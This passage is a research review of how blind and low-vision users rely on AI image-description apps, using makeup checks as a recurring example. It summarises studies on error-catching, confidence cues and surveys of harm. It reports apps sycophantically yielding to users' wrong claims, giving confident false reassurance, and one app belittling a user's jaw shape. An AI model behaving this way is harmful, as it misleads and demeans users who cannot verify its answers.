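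When participants got stuck, the researchers gave them one action at a time, describing how each part felt and how to confirm the result by touch, such as by checking that each slot in the organiser held only one smooth panel. Participants made nearly 80% fewer requests for clarification than they had with the AI apps. About 80% of the apps' replies had relied on colours, part labels or figures, even after users said that they were blind and asked for something they could feel. Makeup instructions could fail in the same way. Someone who can't see the colour can't follow "blend where the colour looks heavier", but she can find the right place by touch if told to "blend two finger-widths in front of your left ear".

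### When users judge the answers themselves

A team led from the University of Maryland followed people using Be My AI in their daily lives, whereas the manual study tested a few difficult tasks in a room with researchers. For *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) recruited 11 blind people, four of them totally blind, for a lab session, a 10-day diary and an interview. They wanted to know whether users could steer the app's answers, for example by asking for less detail or explaining their goal. Participants contributed 418 interactions, 363 of them from the diaries.

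Long answers were the most obvious problem. In the diaries, users typed or dictated a median of 10 words per interaction and got back a median of 160. At the time, Be My AI described the photo before the user could ask anything, and more than half the participants found this a serious limitation. One woman looking for her keys said she already had a question in mind before taking the picture. Similarly, someone checking her chin might first have to hear about her hair, her jumper and the wall behind her. *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles to understand blind* (Mirchandani, 2026), an October news report that appears to be about the same study, also emphasises long answers that miss what the user needed to know.

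Of the 302 diary interactions in which users typed or dictated up to 60 words, they considered 83% successful. In the diary study of VisionPal, 56.6% of answers were correct. Part of the difference is that an interaction can succeed after several tries, while Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues scored each answer separately. The apps were also different. Users also judged success themselves, so they would report an interaction as successful if they didn't notice a mistake.

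Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues found that a few participants accepted wrong answers, typically about complicated layouts such as microwave control panels and washing machine knobs, where they had no easy way to check. Others caught errors by common sense. When Be My AI gave February 2024 as the expiry date on a bag of salad, one woman knew the salad couldn't be that old. She would have had no reason to doubt a date that was wrong by three days. A false "Your foundation is even" would be similarly hard to catch, because it is plausible to someone who has just tried to make it even.

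In the longest conversations, which ran from eight to 21 turns, participants tended to continue when the app's answers seemed accurate or suggested progress. One woman, confident that the app was correct, spent 10 rounds looking for ranch dressing in her fridge and found it. She could confirm the result by picking up the bottle. Other long conversations failed after a lot of effort.

Poor framing was a common reason for giving up. One woman took three photos of a razor box but never captured the instructions. Another tried many angles to photograph a bottle and asked the app how to improve the picture, but never got a readable one. When the information was missing from the first photo, taking more photos solved the problem in 66% of cases.

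The study covers unhurried use better than hurried use. Participants were not in a hurry in 85% of the diary interactions and were in a familiar place in 88%. Someone checking her face ten minutes before leaving for work has less time to rephrase a question or take another photo. The researchers have published 408 of the interactions, with participants' consent and personal details removed, so others could count how many of the supposed successes were based on a wrong answer.

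### How well the results apply in late 2026

All this software is now old. VisionPal's model dates from August 2024 and ChatGPT's live video from that December. The tests with product manuals used GPT-4-generation models in mid-2025, according to *Lost in Instructions*, a summary of the study published on the accessibility site A11y Paradise. Vision models have improved a great deal since, so a current app would probably do better than these percentages indicate, especially at tasks like reading a dosage or an expiry date.

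Some of the failures persist in newer models, however. The models Islam and colleagues tested still often accepted a user's wrong claim, as ChatGPT did in the peppermint exchange. Those He and Chen tested seldom declined to answer an unanswerable question, so a user who asks whether cheese is mouldy could still get a confident no when the mould is on the far side. Camera guidance has improved, and Google's Guided Vision should help a user fit a razor box in the frame, but that doesn't mean the app would alert them when a brush misses a spot.

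Better accuracy would also mean that users learn about mistakes less often. Suppose that someone asks one question a day and notices one in five of the app's errors. With an app that is wrong 22% of the time, she learns of a mistake about every three weeks. With one that is wrong 5% of the time, it takes about 100 days. She is much better off with the more accurate app, but during those 100 days it will seem to make no mistakes, and she may stop asking her sister.

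## Controlled experiments on noticing errors and on reliability cues

A diary study can miss a flaw that nobody reports, as VisionPal's nearly did with the mouldy cheese. A controlled experiment avoids this because the researchers know in advance which answers are wrong. They can count how many errors people catch, then add a cue, such as a stated confidence level or a second description, and see whether people catch more.

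### Making sense of a wrong answer

People sometimes accept an answer that sounds odd. In *Understanding Blind People’s Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) showed six blind Twitter users 14 tweets with pictures and automatic captions. Four of the captions were completely wrong. The researchers had warned participants that some would be, and explained that "I'm not really sure" meant the software had low confidence.

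In one tweet, Hillary Clinton disagreed with people who thought the country's best days were over. The photo showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption was a low-confidence guess that it showed a man doing a skateboard trick. A 56-year-old participant reasoned that the caption would make sense if the skateboarder was an older man. She had told the researchers that she only half trusted captions and had her daughter look at a picture before she shared it. Even so, she said she would probably have retweeted this tweet.

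Someone checking her makeup could explain away a warning in the same way. If an app says her foundation is even but mentions a darker band along her jaw, she may attribute the band to the bathroom light. Similarly, people interviewed for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) often blamed their own camera work or lighting instead of the model when an app made a minor error.

### How many errors people catch

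In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) counted the errors by a test app that 12 blind and low-vision people caught in their own homes. Each participant had 15 grocery products, including Coke, Diet Coke and two flavours of the same sparkling water. They photographed a product, heard the app's label for it, and said whether the label was right and how certain they were. If the app said "Don't know", they took another photo. They went through all the products twice.

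The app's labels were right 76% of the time. On average, participants noticed only 49% of its errors, though they rarely rejected a correct label. Based on these averages, about one in seven of the labels they accepted was wrong.

Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had missed an error. They felt certain or very certain in 90% of the cases where they accepted a correct label and 84% of those where they accepted a wrong one. Eight of the 12 didn't think errors were hard to identify.

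Participants didn't get better at catching errors with practice either. They caught 51% in the first round and 46% in the second, which wasn't a significant difference, though their average decision time fell from 6.8 seconds to 4.2. Hong and Kacorri point out that both rounds took place in one session, so people might improve over weeks of use.

Touch helped participants tell some products apart. One man could distinguish chicken broth from diced tomatoes because broth is more liquid, but a can of Coke feels just like a can of Diet Coke. Another participant discovered an error only when the app called both cans of sparkling water apricot. Touch is less useful for checking foundation, and a user has only one face, so they can't catch a mistake by comparing the app's answers for two items.

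People probably catch fewer errors in daily life than in this experiment, where they knew the app made mistakes and had to judge every label. Hong and Kacorri also asked participants about the apps they normally used. In nine of the 20 pairings of a person with an app, the person never verified the output.

The test app gave only short labels, but current apps write whole paragraphs. For *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024) had six AI models and experienced image describers write long answers to 600 VizWiz questions. Twenty blind or low-vision people and 20 sighted people then rated answers by the human describers, Google's Gemini and GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that accepted images.

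The blind evaluators rated answers from all three sources as highly plausible, averaging 0.84 out of 1. Sighted evaluators who had the photo rated Gemini's answers much less correct than the others because they contained false information. Huh and colleagues conclude that blind people tend to find incorrect answers more plausible than sighted people do. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because sighted people with the photo rated how correct an answer was, while everyone else rated how likely it was to be correct. Much of the gap may come from having the photo.

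A newer experiment suggests that people still find few problems in a single answer. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, asked 15 blind and low-vision people to point out anything unreliable in AI descriptions of difficult images. Participants had up to four minutes per image, and when they had only one description, they flagged about one claim for every two images. This figure doesn't show what share of the unreliable claims they found.

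### Stating how sure the app is

MacLeod and colleagues also tested whether the wording of a caption could make people more sceptical. In an online experiment, 100 blind and visually impaired Twitter users read ten tweets with captions. Everyone got the same captions, but the statement of confidence took one of four forms:

| | Stresses being right | Stresses being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "There's an 80% chance" | "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong" |
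| Words | "I'm really confident" | "There's a small chance I could be wrong" |

Stressing the chance of error made people trust a caption less when it didn't fit its tweet, with an average rating of 1.8 instead of 2.0 on a three-point scale. People who saw this wording also found ill-fitting captions less helpful for understanding the image (3.4 against 3.8 out of 5) and well-fitting ones more helpful (4.0 against 3.8). Stating the chance in numbers worked as well as stating it in words. Overall trust in the captions averaged 3.9 out of 5 and did not differ significantly with the wording.

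These effects are small and may not extend to makeup. When a caption fitted its tweet, the wording had no effect on trust. A woman who has just blended her foundation expects to hear that it is even, so adding "there's a small chance I could be wrong" may do little to make her doubt a false "even", the error she most needs to catch.

A confidence statement also misleads if the confidence score it is based on is wrong. The captioning software assigned 98% confidence to a caption that described an alligator on a golf course as a horse on a green field.

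Hedging can push users towards a less accurate model. Huh and colleagues found that GPT-4V declined to answer 82% of unanswerable questions, compared with 14% for Gemini, but it also hedged on many questions that did have answers. Blind evaluators said that detail raised their trust and expressions of uncertainty lowered it. They trusted Gemini's short, confident answers, which sighted people with the photo judged the least correct. A company whose app is more open about its uncertainty could therefore lose users to a competitor whose app sounds more confident.

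Hedges are most useful when they appear only on wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment with 210 people, who are not described as blind. They read the record of a puzzle task up to a "worker's" reply to an instruction to place a piece, then judged whether the worker had got it right. One group could see the board, while the others had only the messages.

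| What participants had | Average rating of correctness (0–100) | Right replies rated higher than wrong ones by |
|---|---|---|
| Generic message | 77.6 | −0.1 |
| Message with a description | 67.3 | 16.8 |
| Hedged message | 56.1 | 27.7 |
| View of the board | 53.7 | 26.6 |
| Self-hedged message (exploratory) | 61.5 | 8.8 |

With a generic message, people couldn't tell right replies from wrong ones at all, and they rated both highly. "Looks great" is also a generic message. Hedged messages helped people about as much as seeing the board did. Self-hedged messages sounded about as unsure (56.6 out of 100 for apparent confidence, against 58.5 for the hedged messages) but helped much less, so sounding doubtful isn't enough to give people the same help.

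An app might decide when to hedge by asking the model how confident it is. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) reports tests of this on small vision models with increasingly murky images. The researchers worded the request in three ways for two of the models, and one wording told the models to give a low number if the image was too unclear. Changing the wording raised or lowered the confidence numbers, but they never tracked the models' accuracy. Larger models may do better, but an app maker would need to check this on dim, blurred selfies before letting its app say "90 per cent sure".

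Even an accurate hedge can be misunderstood. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that people vary substantially in how much doubt they read into hedging language, so "looks fairly even" may sound like approval to one woman and like a reason to start again to another.

### Comparing nine descriptions of one photo

A long description often mixes true and false details, so one confidence statement can't cover all of it. Chen and colleagues built a prototype that instead shows where several descriptions of the same image disagree.

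The prototype sends the image and the user's question three times each to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which produces nine descriptions. Repeating a question can produce a different answer because the models' word choice is partly random. The user can also have the prototype reword the question, and wording can matter a lot for questions about appearance. When Chen and colleagues asked Gemini whether some clothes matched, the answer was that they didn't really. When they asked whether the clothes went well together, the answer was that they were a fairly standard casual combination.

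Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then splits the nine descriptions into single claims and groups the claims about the same thing. If the claims in a group conflict, the model joins them with "or" and notes how many descriptions support each version. It then shortens the long combined description into a summary with three headings: agreements, disagreements and unique mentions.

In an invented makeup photo, a woman has left a strip of bare skin by her left ear and a bare patch beside her nose. She asks whether her foundation is even. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini each produce three descriptions, and all nine describe her cheeks, nose and forehead as even. The six from GPT-4o and Claude also describe her jaw as well blended, but two of Gemini's mention a strip by her left ear. One of Claude's mentions a dark speck under her right eye. The combined description might include this line: "The foundation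 along the jaw is well blended (3 of 3 GPT, 3 of 3 Claude) or leaves a strip by the left ear (2 of 3 Gemini)." The table compares the combined description with her actual face.

| Heading | Summary | Her face |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements | Cheeks, nose and forehead are even | Bare patch beside the nose |
| Disagreements | GPT and Claude: jaw well blended. Gemini: strip by the left ear | Bare strip by the left ear |
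| Unique mentions | Claude: dark speck under the right eye | A freckle |

The disagreement gives her a reason to blend that side again or take a closer photo of it. If she had asked only GPT-4o, she would have left the strip as it was. But the summary lists her nose among the things every model agrees on, although the foundation there has a gap.

In the experiment, each of the 15 participants judged nine images. They had one description for three images, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the combined description with the summary for the other three.

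| | One description | List of nine | Combined description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged as unreliable, per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Rated reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |
| Flags on claims that were in fact sound | 5 of 23 | 17 of 86 | 13 of 104 |

The last row leaves out irrelevant comments and claims that participants flagged as mere opinion. It suggests that participants weren't just flagging claims indiscriminately, since accuracy held up as flags increased. The fivefold increase in flags still overstates the benefit, because nine descriptions contain more wrong claims than one. Chen and colleagues also chose only images likely to confuse the models. Lower trust was appropriate for those images, but the experiment can't show whether people would still trust a good description of an easy photo.

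When participants had more than one description to compare, they doubted claims almost only because the descriptions differed. With one description, they flagged claims because details were missing, the wording was tentative or they knew what models tend to get wrong. With the list, 97 of 101 flags were based on inconsistencies, and with the combined description and summary, 112 of 118 were. A user is therefore unlikely to question nine descriptions that all miss the patch beside her nose. Because the models can share mistakes and all work from one photo, nine matching answers are much weaker evidence than nine independent checks. Chen and colleagues list taking different images as another way to produce variation, but their prototype doesn't do this.

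Counting answers can also lead users to dismiss a correct warning. Participants were often wary of details that only one or two descriptions mentioned. One flagged a true statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had included it. In the makeup example, six answers call the jaw well blended and two correctly mention the strip, so a woman who goes with the majority will ignore the correct answers. When a user is checking for flaws, even a single report of one may deserve a closer look, although it will sometimes be a false alarm.

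Chen and colleagues didn't report how long people took, so the evidence on effort comes from participants' comments. Thirteen of the 15 found the list too much to process, and one complained of having to remember every description. Eleven ranked the summary first because it was short and clear, but three found the combined description overwhelming.

The list is tiring because it takes so long to hear. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues recorded a median of 160 words per answer for Be My AI, so nine answers would take roughly six minutes at an ordinary reading speed of 238 words a minute, although many screen-reader users listen faster. Some people already repeat questions themselves on a smaller scale. One participant in the same study asked about colours "a couple of times to make sure". The summary cuts the listening time, but the user still has to wait while the software collects and combines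 nine answers.

### Scoring a model's explanation

An app could also give reasons for its answer and let the user judge them. Much research on explaining AI uses visual aids such as heatmaps, and *Misfitting With AI* (2024) notes that very little is known about what would help blind people instead. Written explanations are accessible, but they can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested adding a score to the explanation.

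They calculate two scores. *Visual fidelity* measures whether the details in the explanation match the image. A language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a clock on the building?", and a vision model answers them from the image. The score is the share of answers that are yes:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{number of details confirmed}}{\text{number of details checked}}$$

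*Contrastiveness* measures whether the explanation supports the model's answer better than the alternatives. The software hides the answers wherever they appear in the explanation. It then estimates how strongly the remaining text supports each possible answer, and divides the support for the model's answer by the total:

$$\text{contrastiveness} = \frac{\text{support for the model's answer}}{\text{total support for all possible answers}}$$

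In one example, a model answered that a photo taken in the afternoon was taken at noon. Its explanation cited the shadows and a clock on a building, but didn't give the time on the clock. Only half of the details checked out, so fidelity was 0.50. The explanation supported "noon" with a strength of 0.98, but it also supported "afternoon" with 0.72, so contrastiveness was only 0.57. Multiplying the two gives a combined score of about 0.29, which is low enough to be a useful warning that the answer may be wrong.

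The researchers then tested whether such scores help people who can't see the image. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and did not specifically seek blind people. All participants were native English speakers in the United States with at least an undergraduate degree. Each participant read a question, an AI answer and an explanation, then judged whether the answer was right or said they were unsure. Half of the answers were wrong. The table gives results for a set of multiple-choice questions about images, with 300 judgments per row. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

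| Shown with the explanation | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.7% | 14.0% | 44% |
| Random number | 50.7% | 18.0% | 42% |
| Combined score | 45.3% | 8.7% | 36% |
| List of details confirmed and not confirmed | 45.3% | 11.3% | 36% |

With the combined score, people accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected fewer right ones. A random number reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about two-thirds as much, but it did so by making people more doubtful in general. They also rejected more right answers and were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A study that reported only the fall in overreliance would have made the random number look effective.

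Participants also paid little attention to what a score measured, since the results hardly changed when the researchers showed the same number under a different label. A maker could therefore give a poor score in an app an impressive name, and users might trust it just as much. Even with the best score, participants accepted 45% of the wrong answers. He and colleagues warn that people may rely too heavily on the scores.

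For makeup, the main weakness of visual fidelity is that it checks only the details the explanation mentions. Suppose an app says that foundation is even because the skin tone is uniform across the cheeks and forehead. If both details are true, the explanation scores a perfect 1.0 even if the user's chin is bare. Contrastiveness might also miss the omission. It compares possible answers, which the software has to generate when the question is open-ended. If "the chin is bare" isn't among them, the score can't reflect it.

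The scores were also less informative on photos from VizWiz. GPT-4o's answers that were marked wrong had a slightly higher combined score on average than those marked right. This was partly because some answers were marked incorrectly. An expert reviewed 20 of GPT-4o's answers that were marked wrong despite high fidelity and found 12 of them valid. Those photos therefore can't show how well the score would work for GPT-4o.

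A list of confirmed and unconfirmed details may suit a makeup app better than a numerical score. On the VizWiz questions, the list reduced the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 55.3% to 42.0%, while a fidelity score alone reduced it to 44.7%. With a line such as "not confirmed: foundation blended at the left jaw", a user would also know where to feel or point the camera.

Here too the extra information takes time. The researchers made participants wait ten seconds longer than it would take to read the explanation before they could answer. They also paid a small bonus for each correct judgment and deducted one for each mistake. Someone late for work has no such incentive to listen to the whole explanation and its score, and may stop listening after "looks even".

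### Makeup and other finished tasks

None of these experiments tested a cue on makeup. One participant in Chen and colleagues' study suggested using the prototype for makeup, and three mentioned outfits, but no participant tried it on a picture of a person. When the researchers did, GPT-4o declined to describe people, and the other models gave vague descriptions such as "well-defined eyebrows". This left the prototype with few details about the face to compare. Newer models may give more detail, but a cue based on disagreement can't work until the models make specific claims.

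That study's closest evidence on makeup checks comes from images that call for judgments of taste. Participants flagged three false or speculative claims and one opinion about these images when they had one description, then 13 such claims and 11 opinions when they used the combined description and summary. Hearing several answers could similarly help a woman learn that "your blush is too heavy" is an opinion from one model, though it wouldn't tell her how much blush to wear.

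The puzzle experiment comes closer to task verification, because participants judged whether someone had completed a step correctly. However, they were judging another player's work, not their own body or an object they could touch. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) concerns blind and low-vision people who make 3D models and who also need to check whether their work came out as intended. It cites an earlier system, ImageExplorer, in which blind participants explored an image by touch, layer by layer, and became more sceptical of AI errors than when they read captions. With a selfie, a user could touch her chin on the screen and find that the app had no description of it. A fluent caption such as "looks even" would have hidden that gap.

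## Surveys, interviews and personal accounts of trust and harm

A short experiment can count the errors people miss, but it can't show how those errors affect them at work or at home. The American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) asked about these effects in a survey of 1,735 American adults between July and October 2025. All of them used AI at least occasionally, and 1,070 had a disability or health condition. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) presented the main results in March. *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026) followed in August with results for the 622 participants who used AI to describe pictures or read print aloud.

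### Reported harm and rated accuracy

The American Foundation for the Blind's *Harms of AI in Various Contexts* describes a survey that asked users whether a mistake in an AI description had ever hurt them or made their life harder. Blind and low-vision users were more than twice as likely as sighted users to say yes.

| | Blind and low-vision users | Sighted users |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 290 | 332 |
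| Reported a harmful mistake | 61 (21%) | 29 (9%) |
| Used descriptions at least once a day | 51% | 9% |
| Used them to read text | 93% | 60% |
| Used them to describe photos | 78% | 42% |

The sighted group includes 168 people with other disabilities. They reported harm about as rarely as people without disabilities, so the gap seems to come from blindness or from how blind people use the apps, not from disability in general.

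In one case, a participant asked an AI app for the directions on a tube of skin medication, and the app's answer was "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The participant recognised the mistake, stopped using AI for such tasks and decided to always confirm with a person. In another, a participant used an AI tool to help with tax forms that didn't work with a screen reader. It gave them wrong information that would have led to serious filing mistakes if they hadn't checked it with a person.

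Both users discovered the mistake before it caused more serious harm. The medication error was also obviously wrong, since a tube of cream contains no tablets. If the app had told the user to apply the cream four times a day instead of twice, the instruction would have sounded plausible. VisionPal, the app in Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' diary study, made plausible dosing errors like this.

In another case, a blind or low-vision job applicant had to take an automated test that involved reasoning from pictures. The applicant asked ChatGPT what the pictures showed, but its answers kept changing. This may have contributed to the applicant not getting the job, though the applicant could only guess. The changing answers at least gave the applicant a reason to doubt them, which a consistent wrong answer would not have done.

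Among disabled users, 68% called the descriptions mostly or extremely accurate, compared with 59% of nondisabled users. The pattern was reversed for automatic captions of speech, which 50% of disabled users and 59% of nondisabled users called mostly accurate. AFB suggests that disabled people can detect errors in captions more easily than errors in descriptions.

This is plausible, because a caption that makes no sense is often obvious to a deaf reader. But the published ratings can't confirm it, because they cover mixed groups and don't separate out blind users. More than a third of the disabled people who used descriptions could see, and about nine in ten of the disabled people who used captions could hear.

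### Why blind users report more harm

Hanuschock and Silverman suggest two reasons for the gap in reported harm. Blind users often can't check a description by looking, so they have less chance to catch a mistake. Some also ask about medical or financial documents, where a mistake matters more, and sighted users may do this less often.

Frequency of use could matter just as much. If daily users ask for one description a day, weekly users one a week and everyone else one a month, the survey's figures imply that the average blind user hears nearly four times as many descriptions as the average sighted user. Blind users were only 2.4 times as likely to report harm, so frequency alone could explain the whole gap if every description carried the same risk.

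These assumptions are crude, since someone who uses an app "at least once a day" may use it 20 times. The calculation also doesn't show that blind users are safer per description. A user who can't check a description is more likely to be harmed by a mistake but less likely to discover it, and the survey counts only harm that users know about.

The caption results also support the idea that people who rely more on the software report more harm. Of the 54 deaf and hard-of-hearing people who used captions, 13 (24%) reported a harmful mistake, compared with 14 of the 315 nondisabled users (4%). Among deaf and hard-of-hearing people, 54% used captions daily, compared with 20% of hearing users.

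### Trusting an app with a can but not with medicine

Users trust an app more for some tasks than for others. One participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, which drew on six interviews, would double-check an answer about medicine but didn't care whether a can was Coke or Pepsi. In *More Than Just Access*, Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) interviewed 19 blind and low-vision people, who used AI for low-stakes jobs such as drafting emails but preferred a person for medical, financial and navigation questions. The two studies come from the same university and may share some participants, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies.

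Dey and colleagues point out that this approach works only if the user can tell beforehand which answers will matter. A woman might accept a quick "looks even" because she expects to spend the day alone at her desk, then have to meet a client at noon.

Earlier research summarised in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) found that, besides the stakes, the decision to check an answer depends on whether checking is possible and how believable the answer sounds. A false assurance that a user's foundation is even is believable and hard to check, so she may accept it even when she cares a great deal about the result.

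Trust often builds through a run of good answers. In *From Struggle to Success* (2026), a study of an AI assistant that helps screen-reader users operate a computer, one participant was wary at first because other assistants had been misleading, but gradually came to trust this one after consistent, helpful answers. This is a sound way to judge computer instructions, because the user soon finds out if they don't work, but a poor way to judge approvals of makeup, because hidden errors make an app seem more reliable than it is.

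Padma Reddy and colleagues interviewed blind people about product manuals and found that they tried new apps only after hearing about them from peers or in online forums. One switched from Envision to Be My AI after a community discussion. Some participants in Dey and colleagues' study avoided companies they distrusted, but one used such companies' products anyway because they were so useful and accessible.

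A bad answer can end this trust, though often only for one kind of task. The survey participant with the skin medication stopped using AI for medicine labels, but not necessarily for other tasks. But one makeup user in Li and colleagues' study said she stops using an AI once she catches it giving a wrong answer.

All 14 participants in *Beyond Visual Perception* used Be My AI at least once a week, and five used it at least twice a day. Four had caught the app describing objects that weren't there, but still used it at least five times a week. One of them was told there was something behind her, found nothing there and asked a sighted person, who confirmed that the app was wrong.

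Users could sensibly trust Be My AI for some things and not for others. One woman used it three or four times a day, including to check her makeup, but still felt more confident asking a sighted person for feedback on her appearance. Another refused to use it for anything that needed "human subjectivity", especially fashion, but used it about once a week for other things.

This study of 14 people can't show how often a bad answer makes users quit the app, because the researchers recruited only active users.

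### Blaming the photo

When an app makes a mistake, a blind user often can't tell whether the model failed or the photo was poor. People interviewed for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* tended to blame the photo when little was at stake. "It's garbage in, garbage out," said one, who thought the app couldn't identify things if the lighting or distance was wrong. Participants in *Misfitting With AI*, an earlier study of 26 blind people, had similar doubts. One wondered whether the errors came more from "my picture taking skills" than from the app.

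Users who blamed their camera work for wrong answers were partly right, because blur and bad framing do cause errors. But VisionPal's answers often contained something false even when the photo held enough evidence for a correct answer.

Self-blame can stop people from learning when an app is unreliable. Suppose an app approves a woman's foundation and her sister then notices a bare patch on her chin. If the woman decides the bathroom was too dark, she will turn on another light next time and trust the app as much as before. But if the model cannot distinguish her foundation from her skin in any light, the extra light will make her more confident in the answer without making it more reliable.

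The apps may encourage this habit. Be My AI can warn that a photo is blurry or cut off, but it can't warn about a misreading it hasn't detected. Users therefore hear about their own mistakes more often than about the model's. The warnings don't always help them take a better photo. One woman in *Beyond Visual Perception* heard that her picture was blurry and that she should put the label in the frame, but she didn't know how.

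The evidence for self-blame comes from a few interviews, so it can't show how common self-blame is. The interviewees also discussed apps in general, and none of the published examples concerns makeup.

### How people check an answer

*Misfitting With AI* gives the fullest account of how blind people check what an app tells them. Its interviews took place in autumn 2023, when Be My AI was new. All 26 participants used Seeing AI, but only seven used Be My AI. The examples in the table come from that study and from *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*. The last column contains inferences about makeup.

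| Check | Example | Use for checking foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Touch or sound | Feeling that a supposed ice pop was a pack of corn on the cob | Can find thick or wet foundation, but not a difference in colour |
| Another photo | Taking three or four pictures from different angles | May bring a hidden patch into view |
| Another question | "Are you sure that's a red shirt?" | May make the model examine a missed area, or just change its answer |
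| Another app or device | Comparing a barcode scan with an AI description of a can | Helps if the second app doesn't make the same mistake |
| A person | Asking a driver what colour a shirt is | Can judge colour, edges and symmetry |

The strongest checks don't rely on an AI model's interpretation of an image. One participant asked Be My AI for the extension number of his office phone, then dialled the number it gave and reached the school counsellor, which showed that the number was wrong. A barcode also identifies a product without relying on the model's interpretation. A woman checking her foundation has fewer such options because she has no barcode to scan.

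Blind users can sometimes check a colour indirectly by touch. When Seeing AI told one participant that a dress shirt was light blue, they recognised from the material that it was their lavender one. This works because each shirt feels different, but two shades of foundation can feel the same.

Asking the app again is much less reliable, because it may change a right answer or repeat a wrong one. The person who asked about the red shirt said the app might apologise and say that, "looking closer", the shirt was maroon. The second answer may be right, but ChatGPT also apologised when it wrongly changed its answer about a spray bottle from grapefruit to peppermint. Be My AI called a user's white cane a hiking pole and didn't change its answer when the user asked which of the two it was.

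Checking with a second app may not resolve the uncertainty. When one participant photographed a room, TapTapSee and Seeing AI gave conflicting descriptions, one mentioning a clock and the other a hat. The participant wondered whether it was either. For another participant, Be My AI listed the buttons on a grill in the wrong order, and Seeing AI didn't help because it couldn't read the symbols on the buttons well.

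Checking with a person can also show that the app was right. Be My AI described a vending machine in a school staff room, which seemed odd to a participant who had never come across one in a staff room. A colleague confirmed that it was there. Checks can also teach users when an app is less reliable. One participant compared results with a sighted partner and learned that text recognition did worse on colourful packaging.

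Many participants recommended trying an app first on things the user already knows. One did this in a familiar bar and found that Be My AI listed brands the bar didn't sell. Dey and colleagues similarly describe a participant who caught a measurement error because they already knew the subject. Ingber's deliberately flawed makeup was the same kind of test. Such tests can reveal an app's weaknesses, but when users need the app, they usually don't already know the answer.

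Some people avoided using AI for tasks whose results were hard to check. One participant in *Misfitting With AI* gave the example of checking clothes for stains, which is very similar to checking a face for smudges. Some participants in *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT*, interviewed later, between November 2024 and January 2025, did use Be My AI or Aira to check for stains. Better models may have encouraged people to try tasks that earlier users avoided, but the two studies interviewed different people.

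### An AI mirror with opinions

In January 2026, the BBC published an essay by Milagros Costabel, a blind freelance journalist who uses Be My Eyes as a kind of mirror. *Pitfalls in Assistive Models for the Blind*, a summary of the essay, reports that she used the app while applying skin-care products, and that the app criticised her skin and suggested that "maybe if your jaw was less elongated", her face would be closer to what is "objectively considered beautiful in your culture".

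Costabel also interviewed Joaquín Valentinuzzi, a blind 20-year-old who used AI to choose photos for a dating profile. The AI sometimes got his hair colour wrong and described his expression as neutral when he was smiling, according to TechRepublic's *How AI Mirrors Are Changing the Way Blind People See Themselves* (2026). He said errors like these can make people feel insecure.

Valentinuzzi could catch the second mistake because people can feel themselves smile. He also had his own idea of his hair colour. Someone who asks whether her blush is even has no comparable knowledge, so she might believe an equally wrong answer.

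The head of Envision told Costabel that he was surprised by how many customers use its app for makeup or coordinating outfits, and that their first question is often how they look. This seems to conflict with the VisionPal diaries, where questions about appearance were rare. Many people may ask about their looks when they first try an app and then use it mostly to read things.

### Unnoticed flaws, false criticism and beauty standards

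False reassurance causes harm by leaving the user with an *unnoticed flaw*. A woman might go to an interview with a bare patch on her chin, and people may judge her for it without telling her. In other tasks the damage can be harder to undo. One participant in *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* used Be My AI to check that his apartment number wasn't visible in a photo of him in front of his building. Another asked whether there was a child in a picture, because she doesn't share images of her child on social media. A wrong "no" could lead either of them to publish something private, and they might never find out who had seen it.

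*False criticism* is the harm caused by a false alarm, such as a report that a smiling man looks neutral. He might discard his best photo or, worse, start to doubt his own smile. In makeup, an example is the app that repeatedly reported flaws in Paige's foundation when the foundation was even.

The remark about Costabel's jaw caused a different kind of harm, *pressure from narrow beauty standards*. Even if the model described the shape of her jaw correctly, it also compared her to an ideal and presented that ideal as objective. A more accurate model could make the same remark. She also can't blend away the shape of her jaw as she could a smudge.

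The women in Li and colleagues' study wanted frank criticism of makeup they had just applied and could correct, so an app that avoided all criticism would fail them. An app can tell a user that her blush stops abruptly near her left ear without ranking her face.

Psychologists worry that AI judgments of beauty could contribute to anxiety and depression. Helena Lewis-Smith of the University of Bristol told Costabel that AI lets blind people compare themselves with descriptions of other people and with what the AI might consider "the perfect version of them". Blind people can't check the AI's judgment against what they see in a mirror, as sighted people can.

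This is a reasonable concern, but not yet a measured effect. TechRepublic notes that few studies have examined how these tools' errors and biases affect blind people. Its evidence of biased standards comes from AI image generators, which tend to produce idealised Western bodies. Apps that describe photos work differently, although both kinds of model may learn from similar pictures. Costabel's experience shows that an app's descriptions can also reflect such standards, but not how often they do.

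### What users say they gained

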